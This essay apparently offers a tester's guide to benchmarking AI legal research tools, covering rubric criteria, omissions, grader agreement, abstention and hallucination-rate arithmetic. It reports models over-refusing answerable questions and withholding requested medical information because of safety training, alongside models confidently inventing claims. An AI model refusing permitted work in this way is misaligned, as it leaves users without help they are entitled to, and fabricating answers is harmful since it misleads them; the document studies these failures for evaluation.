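Legal questions usually have a more definite set of required points than a request about the effects of sport. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the testing company Vals AI built *Legal Research Bench* around such points. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law and about nine criteria for each, which they judged individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a correct answer. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and at least one criterion of weight 3 covers the central legal conclusion. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered the questions using web and case-law search.

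Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 85.4% of the available weight, but it met every criterion with valid sources on only 42.9% of the questions. A gap of roughly this size is expected when a question has many criteria. An answer with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would meet all nine 23% of the time. The model's rate was higher, probably because its misses were concentrated in the harder questions.

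Across all 13 models, 29.5% of the answers missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed the source check, because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the answer claimed.

One of the published questions shows why a tester needs to check both an answer's points and its citations. A Virginia freight company leased two refrigerated trailers that broke down and wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, met all 12 but cited nothing. Both answers failed. Under the Stanford rubric, the first would probably count as accurate and the second as incomplete, if neither contained a false statement.

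The share of answers that meet every criterion also depends on how finely the experts divide the law into points. The models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Questions with longer lists may be harder, but part of the drop occurs because each added criterion is another chance to fail. A low pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists were.

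Omissions are harder to judge in summaries, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before trial. A language model extracts the facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the AI summary. The lawyer then decides which facts to add. The prototype also checks citations. In one example, a summary said that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited passage gave only the amount, not the type of policy. The team demonstrated the prototype on nine transcripts and reported no omission rates, so the paper offers a useful design for a checking tool but doesn't show how much AI summaries leave out.

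*Gavel* (2026) grades summaries of long legal cases against a fixed checklist. On one set of 40 cases, the match with the reference was 0.96 for the filing date, 0.56 for the remedy sought and 0.34 for the factual basis. A lawyer would usually care much more about the factual basis than the filing date. Separate scores for each kind of point are worth reporting because a summary can get a reasonable average mostly from the easy ones.

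### Omissions and wrong advice in medicine

The most detailed evidence that separates omissions from wrong statements comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had sent a written question to a specialist. Together, the cases list 4,249 actions that a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher counts as harm from omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as harm from wrong advice. For an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for example, leaving out the standard antibiotic is an omission and prescribing opioids is wrong advice. The harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

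The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four medical RAG tools. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that checked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much a competent doctor would miss. The automated grader often counted actions as omitted when the response only implied them, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Still, requiring three physicians to agree that an omission was severe should have removed many of the trivial ones. The share may well be different in law, where wrong statements about cases are common, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

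### Can a language model notice what is missing?

Model graders are much better at checking for items on a given list than at noticing omissions by themselves. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders without such a list. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. Eight designs of model grader then scored the notes using the consultation transcript.

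The eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where random guessing would get 50%. When judging one note at a time, as a grader would in practice, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than clean ones. Rewording the instructions and asking eight times instead of once made little difference. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the grader no text to check.

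Results improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 6.2% of the clean notes but still only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. These results call for caution because the main tests allowed the graders no extended reasoning, so stronger settings might do better, and because the team works for Composo, which sells this kind of automated evaluation. People are not necessarily good at the task either. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though they did about equally well on omissions and false statements.

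When experts supply the list of criteria, model graders agree with them about as well as the experts agree with each other. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and a model, GPT-5.4, judge 341 criteria. The model's kappa with the attorneys' majority view was 0.715, and the average kappa between pairs of attorneys was 0.644. Wu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.804 between their grader and physicians, compared with 0.784 among the physicians.

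These figures combine points that are present with points that are missing, but the legal results allow a rough estimate for the missing ones, which matter most here. The attorneys marked 32.3% of the criteria as failed, and the model passed some of these, equal to 5.6% of all criteria. It therefore missed about one in six of the failures that the attorneys found (5.6/32.3). It also failed about one in ten of the criteria that the attorneys had passed. For an answer with nine criteria, that is enough error to justify having a person check the result.

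Graders can also agree closely and still miss omissions if their rubric doesn't penalize them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied cases in which models withheld medical information because of their safety training rather than weak evidence, but the grading problem is the same. A model grader found no harm from omission in 477 of 551 responses (86.6%) that a more structured grading had marked as harmful, though that grading also came from a model and could be wrong. Two physicians who used the first grader's rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The rubric gave low harm scores to responses that referred the patient to somewhere useful, even if they left out the information the patient had asked for. A legal rubric could have the same fault if it let "consult a local attorney" count as covering a deadline.

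### When the expert list is incomplete

Expert lists have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinical notes from two public collections, which other researchers use as reference answers, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the collection with more discrepancies, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good short note can leave out some of what a patient said. But a tool that recorded one of those missing facts might get no credit for it. Wu and colleagues had specialists review the original advice for their cases, and the specialists changed the recommendations or added missing case details in 61% of the cases.

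How people build the list of points an answer should cover affects what the list leaves out. At TREC, the points come from documents that someone has already judged relevant, so a fact that appears only in a document nobody found can't be on the list. In law, that could exclude a controlling case that goes against the client, which a lawyer may have a duty to disclose. Letting a model draft the points saves time, but Pradeep and colleagues suspect that the draft influences the people who edit it. In their study, fully automated scores agreed better with scores based on edited drafts than with scores based on points people wrote without a draft, although the points written without a draft covered only 20 questions.

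Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. They merged the duplicates and had physicians rate what was left. The resulting list is less likely to reflect one expert's habits, but it can still miss anything that all eight models overlooked.

Experts also need a written rule for what counts as vital. When Fox and colleagues had two models rate the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.177. With a rubric it was 0.662, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of details. For legal questions, the rule might count a point as vital if omitting it could change the advice to the client. Each list should also state the date it applies to, as the questions in *Legal Research Bench* do where the law may change.

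Graders should expect some correct answers to include points that are not on the list. In the *Gavel* results, a model gave dates for a court decree in 10 of the 40 cases where the reference had none. The model may have invented the dates, or the reference may have been incomplete. The grader has to check the court record to find out. If an extra point is correct and necessary, the tester should add it to the list and regrade every tool's answer to that question.

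## Choosing questions, including ones the tool should decline

A list of required points only helps with questions the tool could have answered, and a good test also needs questions it should decline. If the score is the share of right answers, a test with only answerable questions rewards guessing, because a guess may earn a point and a refusal never does. A test with only questions the tool should decline would give full marks to a tool that refused everything. Testers have mixed the two kinds since SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test that added unanswerable questions that look answerable.

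### What each type of question calls for

Only one of the five types below calls for a plain refusal.

| Type | Example | Right response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Which causation standard applies to the Florida worker's medical-leave claim? | State the but-for test and cite *Lapham* | Missing the controlling case |
| Absent from the collection | How does a statute passed last week change notice periods, when the collection ends last month? | Report that the search found nothing, and how recent the collection is | Denying that the statute exists |
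| Unsettled | What is the rule on a point that divides the appeals courts? | Describe the split and cite both sides | Presenting one side as the law |
| Underspecified | How long does a tenant have to file a claim about broken heating? | Ask where the tenant lives, and give whatever holds everywhere | Giving one state's deadline |
| False premise | Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*? | Explain that she joined the majority | Inventing her reasons |

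A tool can easily confuse an absent answer with a false premise, because in both cases its search finds nothing about the thing the user named. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, studied this confusion using the video game Minecraft, whose online encyclopedia records when each item appeared. They gave models only pages from before April 2025 and then asked about later additions. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B, an open model, replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give none. The armor actually gives four points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for the claim.

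A lawyer who asks about a statute passed last week could get the same kind of reply. The test should therefore include both types, and preferably some document in the collection should contradict each false premise. Otherwise the tool has no evidence for correcting the user, and the best honest response is "I found nothing."

If the tester also records each question's type in her advance note, she can see afterwards which types a tool handles badly. Drozdov and colleagues, for example, tag the questions in *Legal Research Bench* that involve conflicting authorities or depend on whether a rule is still good law.

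### Two ways to make the wrong decision

Leaving aside what the answer says, a tool can make two right decisions and two wrong ones:

| | Tool answers | Tool declines |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is sufficient | Right decision, though the answer may still be wrong | Over-abstention |
| Evidence is insufficient | False commitment | Correct abstention |

The over-abstention rate is the share of questions the tool declines among those with sufficient evidence. The false-commitment rate is the share it answers among those with insufficient evidence. The two rates have different denominators, so their sum has no fixed value.

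Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks which of five holdings the court attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Every item also had a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. The published percentages for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash work out to roughly these counts:

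| | Picked a holding | Picked "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Right holding on the list (3,644 items) | 3,491 | 153 |
| Right holding missing (1,670 items) | 631 | 1,039 |

Gemini's over-abstention rate was therefore 4.2% and its false-commitment rate 37.8%. About 360 of the 3,491 picks in the top row were also wrong, so a tester has to grade the answers as well as the decisions to answer or decline. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely declined when the right holding was among the options (2.6%), but it picked a holding in 81.1% of the items that had no right one. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option, had the lowest false-commitment rate, 30.1%, and by far the highest over-abstention rate, 26.2%.

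A raw count of refusals is a poor measure of whether a model detects missing evidence. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. The model they call ChatGPT Astra declined 74.1% of the questions without a right answer, but it also declined 63.0% of the questions that had one. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never declined in either condition. On average, removing the right answer raised the refusal rate by only about five percentage points.

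The models had to answer from memory, without the research papers, so a model could lack the knowledge to pick the right answer even when it was on the list. This probably explains some of what Wilcox and colleagues count as false abstention, so Astra was not necessarily too cautious. The published scores imply that, when a right answer was available, Astra was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered, while Sol was right on fewer than six in ten. In a test of a research tool, "sufficient" should mean that the documents given to the tool were enough to answer the question.

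### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

If the answerable questions in a test are about contracts and the others are about maritime law, a difference in refusal rates might come from the subject. The cleanest solution is to ask the same question several times with different retrieved passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this with 500 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, in one of four conditions:

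- Supportive: all five slots hold a passage known to contain or support the answer. Most questions had only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
- Degraded: three slots hold supporting passages, and the other two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that don't contain the answer.
- Missing: all five passages are of that second kind.
- Misleading: one supporting passage has its answer replaced with a wrong one, and the other four don't contain the answer.

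The model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and decline in the other two. The irrelevant passages should come from the top of the search results, because these resemble what a real search returns when it fails. Passages chosen at random would make the gap too obvious.

The misleading passages took the most work. Software found the answer in a supporting passage, replaced it throughout with something of the same type, such as another person's name, and checked that the original was gone. For example, it turned a passage about the singer Tami Lynn into one about "Anne Archer". Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed a clean replacement, and those questions were easier than the rest. An audit of 200 replacements found 26 that didn't make sense, for instance because the new name belonged to the wrong category. Small models that declined nearly every question in the missing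 condition often answered in the misleading one.

Declining in the misleading condition is a lot to ask, though. The model had instructions to use only the passages, one passage gave a clear answer, and nothing in the other four contradicted it. A model could detect the problem only by remembering the real answer. Legal testers can build a fairer version from real authorities that are outdated or not binding, because the court and the date give the tool a clue. For the Florida worker's question, the four conditions might look like this:

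| Condition | Passages supplied | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The parts of *Lapham* that state the test | But-for causation, citing *Lapham* |
| Degraded | The same, among passages on medical leave that don't mention causation | The same answer |
| Missing | Only the passages that don't mention causation | The passages don't settle the standard |
| Misleading | The same, plus an older district court ruling that required only a motivating factor | One district court took this view, but the passages include no binding authority |

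Legal texts repeat information, so a question may still be answerable after the key passage is deleted. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* starts with Butler and Butler's 100 questions on Victorian criminal law. To make a question unanswerable, it removes the supporting passage and every other passage from the same part of the manual, so that the answer deleted with section 5.7.3 cannot be found in section 5.7.11. It then replaces them with ten other passages, chosen at random, by keyword or by embedding.

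A tester can also remove only part of the evidence. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean law, includes 107 questions where the model receives some of the statutes it needs and must recognise that another one is missing. These questions seem especially useful for catching partial answers, since the tool has enough evidence to write something true and well cited but incomplete.

All of these designs require control over the retrieved text, which the buyer of a commercial product usually doesn't have. She can paste passages into the question, although this skips the search. If the product lets users filter by date, she can exclude the year of the controlling case and see whether the tool detects that something is missing. As Demir says of the CaseHOLD test, though, a constructed gap covers only one way for authority to be missing. In practice, the case might also be overruled, come from the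 wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

### Invention and over-abstention in LIT-RAGBench

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, used matched conditions to compare 15 models. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They then asked the same 54 questions without the relevant documents, and added three with contradictory documents and three with documents cut off partway. That made 60 questions to decline. They also translated everything into English. The table converts some of their results into counts:

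| Model | Failed to decline, of 60 (Japanese / English) | Declined an answerable question, of 54 (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 / 2 | 8 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 / 4 | 3 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13 / 8 | 2 / 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 / 7 | 4 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 / 10 | 11 / 12 |

When the evidence was missing, many models made plausible claims that the documents didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4 did this least and would have ranked first on a test with only questions that should be declined. But in English it beat GPT-5 by just two questions out of 60, which could easily be chance, and it wrongly declined 20 answerable questions, compared with GPT-5's five. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did badly at both declining and answering when it should, so a model that often invents claims can also refuse too many answerable questions.

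Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer now. When the same questions appeared in English, Sonnet declined questions it should have answered more than twice as often, and most models were less likely to answer questions they should have declined. The translation may have changed some questions slightly, but a tester still shouldn't assume that results in one language carry over to another.

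Some of the over-abstention may also come from the test's design. Itai and colleagues split large tables into pieces, shuffled them, and still counted the evidence as sufficient. Nearly all the models failed on these tables and often declined to answer. A person given the same pieces might reasonably have declined too.

### AbstentionBench and what came after it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), assembled at Meta, is the best-known collection of questions to decline. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, in six groups. The groups cover unknown answers, false premises, answers that have changed since the model's training, personal opinion, missing background details, and missing details about what the user wants. One underspecified question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. The datasets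 also include answerable questions.

Larger models were barely better at declining than smaller ones. The two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse than the versions without it, and often made up the missing detail. The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now obsolete, but the result on reasoning has held up at least in part. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and found the same weakness.

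Researchers still use AbstentionBench, but it has three drawbacks for testing a research tool. It doesn't involve retrieval. Some of its labels go out of date, because a model with later training or live search can answer its questions about recent events. It also defines abstention very broadly. A response can count if it expresses caveats or answers only part of the question, so a tool could get credit for declining when it gave a wrong answer with a warning.

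Newer tests add search, and their results appear to conflict. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. In *DeclineCraft*, by contrast, a single search raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, averaged over 27 models with various settings.

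The difference probably comes from the questions. Xie and colleagues asked things that no document could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and searching for these returns related material that makes the model more likely to answer. The Minecraft questions had real answers that the collection lacked. A model given a list of older armor types could identify copper as missing, whereas a model given no documents tended to guess or say the item didn't exist. The two studies' results on repeated searching are more similar. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to twice more, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. They also found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date, so a buyer can't assume that the latest model will be good at declining.

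### Real questions or hard ones

Questions from real users show how often a problem arises in practice, but most of them may be too easy to reveal much about a tool's limits. Hard questions reveal more per hour of grading, but their failure rate is a poor guide to how often the tool fails in ordinary work. Xie and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from earlier benchmarks and acknowledge that real searches may look different. A law firm could draw one set of questions from its past research requests, with client details removed, and write a second set of hard ones. It should report the results for each set separately, because the mix of questions can greatly change the overall failure rate.

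Questions the tool should decline also need to resemble the answerable ones, or the tool may recognize them by their style. Xie and colleagues matched each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar length and topic. For example, they made "What is the capital of Georgia?" answerable by adding "the country of" before "Georgia". Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have suggested that the answer was newer than the collection.

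The Georgia example also shows how debatable these labels can be. Many Americans would consider "Atlanta" a good answer, and a tool that gave both capitals would be more helpful than one that only asked which Georgia the user meant.

### Certifying that no answer exists

Showing that a collection lacks an answer is much harder than showing that it contains one. A failed search is weak evidence that the answer is missing. In *DeclineCraft*, the standard search missed the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues therefore relied mainly on dates, using facts from pages created after the collection ended. A second model then compared each question with the closest older passages, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They found none that the older pages answered, but dropped 21 malformed ones. The Arctic study had no expert review,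 so nobody knows how many of its supposedly wrong options are right.

A sensible minimum for a legal test is to have one lawyer write the question and another try to answer it, using a different search method and recording where she looked. Every certificate needs a date, and a certificate for an unsettled question also needs a citation for each side. If the tester can't inspect a vendor's collection, publication dates are probably the safest basis for claiming that something is absent from it.

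The tester also has to decide how to score a tool that answers correctly from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes 18 questions whose answers, its authors verified, were not in the collection. It penalises every attempt to answer them, even a correct one, on the reasoning that a tool that ignores its documents when its memory is right will also ignore them when its memory is wrong. Thakur and colleagues let models use both the documents and their memory. The strict rule seems better in law, because the user needs an authority to cite, but the tester should still record that the answer was true.

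### Recognising a refusal

Tools sometimes decline a question without saying so. A response may describe the history of a statute for three paragraphs without answering the question, or it may open with "I could not find any authority on this" and then give a deadline anyway. Searching responses for phrases such as "I cannot" would misclassify both. It is better to count a response as an answer if it contains a sentence that the user could act on as the answer, and as a decline otherwise, regardless of its length or disclaimers.

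Language models can apply such a rule fairly well. The grading model in *DeclineCraft* matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, and most of the disagreements were about responses that admitted ignorance and then denied the premise. The grader in *AbstentionBench*, a small model, matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt, as *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces it, also indicates whether a model should decline the question. That could bias the result, so it is safer to hide the expected response from both human and model graders.

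A tool builder can avoid the problem by making the model put its decision in a separate field, as Setiawan did, or in a fixed phrase. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to write exactly "I don't know", which software can detect without a grader. Safety refusals belong in a separate test, as in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

### Keeping questions out of training data

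A model that was trained on a test question may have memorized the expected response, even when that response is to decline. The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413. But testing a commercial tool requires sending it the questions, so the tester should check whether the vendor is allowed to train on them and keep some in reserve for later rounds.

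Testers can also keep writing new questions. They can regenerate *DeclineCraft* with a later cut-off date as the game grows, and in law they can write questions about new statutes and rulings. Invented companies and people, as in *LIT-RAGBench*, also work well when the tester supplies the documents. They are less suitable for a tool that searches real case law, because a question about an invented case becomes a false-premise question. The tester can still invent the client's name and circumstances.

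She can check for leaks by asking the questions with search turned off or putting them to a similar model without search. A right answer then suggests that the question tests memory at least as much as research. Demir found that the strongest models could pick the right holding about three times in four from the case citation alone, without reading the passage. Yet hiding only the names and citations in the passage lowered the models' scores by just 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so they did not depend on recognising the case. Running both checks gives a better estimate of how much familiarity with a question inflates the score.

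## Calculating error rates and weighing refusals against false answers

To turn labeled responses into rates that people can compare, the tester must decide which responses belong in the denominator and how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. Either decision can reverse the ranking of two tools. The example here uses the test by Magesh and colleagues because they published counts for every task. The counts describe products from 2024, so they are used only to show the arithmetic.

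| Tool (202 questions each) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 |
| GPT-4, without search | 98 | 17 | 87 |

### Three hallucination rates from the same counts

The study's headline hallucination rate is a share of all 202 questions. A tester could also divide by the accurate and hallucinated answers only, or by every response that wasn't accurate:

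| Tool | Share of all questions | Share of accurate and hallucinated answers | Share of everything not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34/202 = 17% | 34/165 = 21% | 34/71 = 48% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66/202 = 33% | 66/151 = 44% | 66/117 = 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34/202 = 17% | 34/74 = 46% | 34/162 = 21% |
| GPT-4, without search | 87/202 = 43% | 87/185 = 47% | 87/104 = 84% |

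Ask Practical Law AI ties for the best rate in the first column, has nearly the worst in the second, and has the best by a wide margin in the third. All three rates are based on the same 34 hallucinations. They differ mostly because the first and third denominators include the tool's 128 incomplete responses and the second does not.

A law firm can use the first rate to estimate how often its lawyers would get a false response to questions like these. The second is closer to what a lawyer needs when she has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be false. The third is how often a tool's response is false rather than incomplete when it isn't accurate.

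The third rate can get worse when a tool improves. Suppose an update had replaced 20 of Lexis+ AI's 37 incomplete answers with accurate ones and left its hallucinations unchanged. The rate would have risen from 48% to 67% (34/51), although no user would have been worse off.

The second rate has a different problem because its denominator excludes uncited answers as well as refusals, and a lawyer who gets a true answer without a citation has still got an answer. If all 128 of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete responses were refusals, it answered 74 questions and hallucinated on 46% of them. If all 128 were uncited answers, it answered every question and hallucinated on 17%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and Westlaw's is between 33% and 44%, so the counts don't show which tool's answers were more reliable or what share of questions each tool answered. A tester can avoid these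 problems by counting refusals, irrelevant answers and uncited answers separately.

Sampling error is larger when the denominator is smaller. Ask Practical Law AI's 46% is based on 74 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 57%. The rates for Westlaw and GPT-4 fall well within that range. Magesh and colleagues likewise concluded that when the two legal tools responded directly, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

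GPT-4's 84% in the last column may partly reflect its instructions. To make its responses comparable with those of the legal tools, the researchers told it "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary" and asked it to cite cases. A model with those instructions will probably decline less often. A fair comparison of refusal rates therefore depends on knowing what each system was told about refusing.

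### The AA-Omniscience test

One current test, *AA-Omniscience*, uses a denominator much like the third. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave models 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The models get no documents or search, and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

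A grading model puts each response into one of four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

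The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate differs from the third rate above in one respect, because an uncited answer can be correct here, but the legal study counted it as incomplete.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, despite the instructions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64% respectively, or about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions.

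Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company moved to a 3,000-question version that dropped questions that had become too easy. By December, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an index of 67 and accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which leaves about 9 that it declined or answered only partly. Its three error rates are therefore roughly 12% (of all questions), 13% (of its right and wrong answers combined), and 57% (of the questions it did not get right).

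The lowest hallucination rates were 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort). Fable's rate of 57% was about 14 times as high, but the gap in how often the models gave false answers was smaller, because Fable had fewer misses for the rate to apply to. Fable still gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions, compared with at most 4% for the two Gemini models.

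LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results on the older question set in September. Neither is likely to know much about 42 professional subjects, so they presumably declined almost every question. A low rate therefore means little without the accuracy figure. None of these numbers is an error rate for a research tool, since a tool with search can look up what its model doesn't know.

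### How the questions and labels change the result

The same counts show that the incomplete rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. Thirty of the 202 legal questions asked only for a case's author, year or formatted citation, and Westlaw's tool gave incomplete responses to 23 of them. Without those 30 questions, its incomplete rate falls from 25% to 16% (28/172) and its hallucination rate rises from 33% to 35%. A lawyer can find the year of a case in seconds with an ordinary search, so the 16% figure is arguably a better guide to how the tool handled legal research.

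Leaving out the same questions also means the other two legal tools are no longer tied. Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate rises to 19% (33/172), while Ask Practical Law AI's stays at 17% (30/172). The difference is only three responses, well within the sampling error.

The mix of questions can change the tools' rankings as well as their rates. Twenty questions asked for a well-established rule, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law. Ask Practical Law AI got 17 of these right and Westlaw's tool got 11. Of another 19 questions, on points where the appeals courts disagree, Ask Practical Law AI got one right and Westlaw's tool got 11. This pattern is not surprising, because Ask Practical Law AI searches practice guides, which are a natural place to look for settled rules.

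A firm can estimate a tool's accuracy on its own work by weighting each type's rate by how often its lawyers ask that type of question:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_j w_j\, a_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of the firm's questions of type $j$, and $a_j$ is the tool's accuracy on that type. If half of a firm's questions were about settled rules and half about disagreements between courts, Ask Practical Law AI would get 45% right and Westlaw's tool 56%. If nine in ten were about settled rules, the figures would be 77% and 55%. Twenty questions per type are too few to base a real decision on, but a firm that logs its research requests could run the same calculation on a larger test.

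Labelling rules can matter about as much. Of Ask Practical Law AI's 128 incomplete responses, 20 were to false-premise questions, where the label can depend on how the company words its refusals. At the extreme, if all 20 should have counted as correct, the tool's accuracy would rise from 20% to 30% (60/202), and its hallucination rate among accurate and hallucinated answers would fall from 46% to 36% (34/94). Westlaw's tool had one such response, so its hallucination rate of 44% would hardly change, and Ask Practical Law AI would then have the lower rate.

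### Pricing a false answer

None of these rates takes account of how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. A simple way to include this is to give 1 point for an accurate answer and 0 for a refusal, and to take away $k$ points for a hallucinated answer. If a tool has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Answering beats refusing when this is above zero. Rearranging gives $p(1+k) > k$, so the tool should answer only if

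$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the tool should always answer. A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

Refusals have a cost too, since the user has spent time and got nothing for it. If a refusal costs $r$ points, the tool should answer when $p - k(1-p) > -r$, which gives

$$p > \frac{k-r}{1+k}$$

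Suppose an accurate answer saves a lawyer 30 minutes, after the time she spends checking it. A false one wastes two hours on average, including the rare ones that nobody catches, and a refusal wastes three minutes. Then $k$ is 4 and $r$ is 0.1, and the threshold is 78%. These times are invented, but a firm could make its own estimates. The rare uncaught error is the hard part to estimate, because a missed deadline can do far more harm than any amount of lost research time.

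The right penalty also depends on the grading rules. The Stanford scheme counts a response as hallucinated even if its only false detail is trivial, so the penalty has to be an average over serious and trivial errors. If a seriously false answer loses 6 points, a harmless mistake loses none, and half of the hallucinated responses contain only harmless mistakes, the average penalty is 3 points.

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a system should decline to classify something, and how the system's error and rejection rates are related. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) gives a modern version that it credits to Chow, in which a system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds its loss from rejecting. The points scheme is the same rule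 with losses measured in points. Compared with an accurate answer, a refusal loses 1 point and a false answer loses $1+k$. The expected loss from answering is therefore $(1-p)(1+k)$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $p$ is below $k/(1+k)$.

To see how the penalty changes what a tool should do, imagine 100 questions and a tool that knows its own chances. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 70% chance on another 40, and a 30% chance on the last 20. It could follow any of three policies:

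| Policy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 | −40 |
| Refuse the 20 hardest | 66 | 14 | 20 | 66 | 52 | 10 |
| Answer only the 40 easiest | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 30 |

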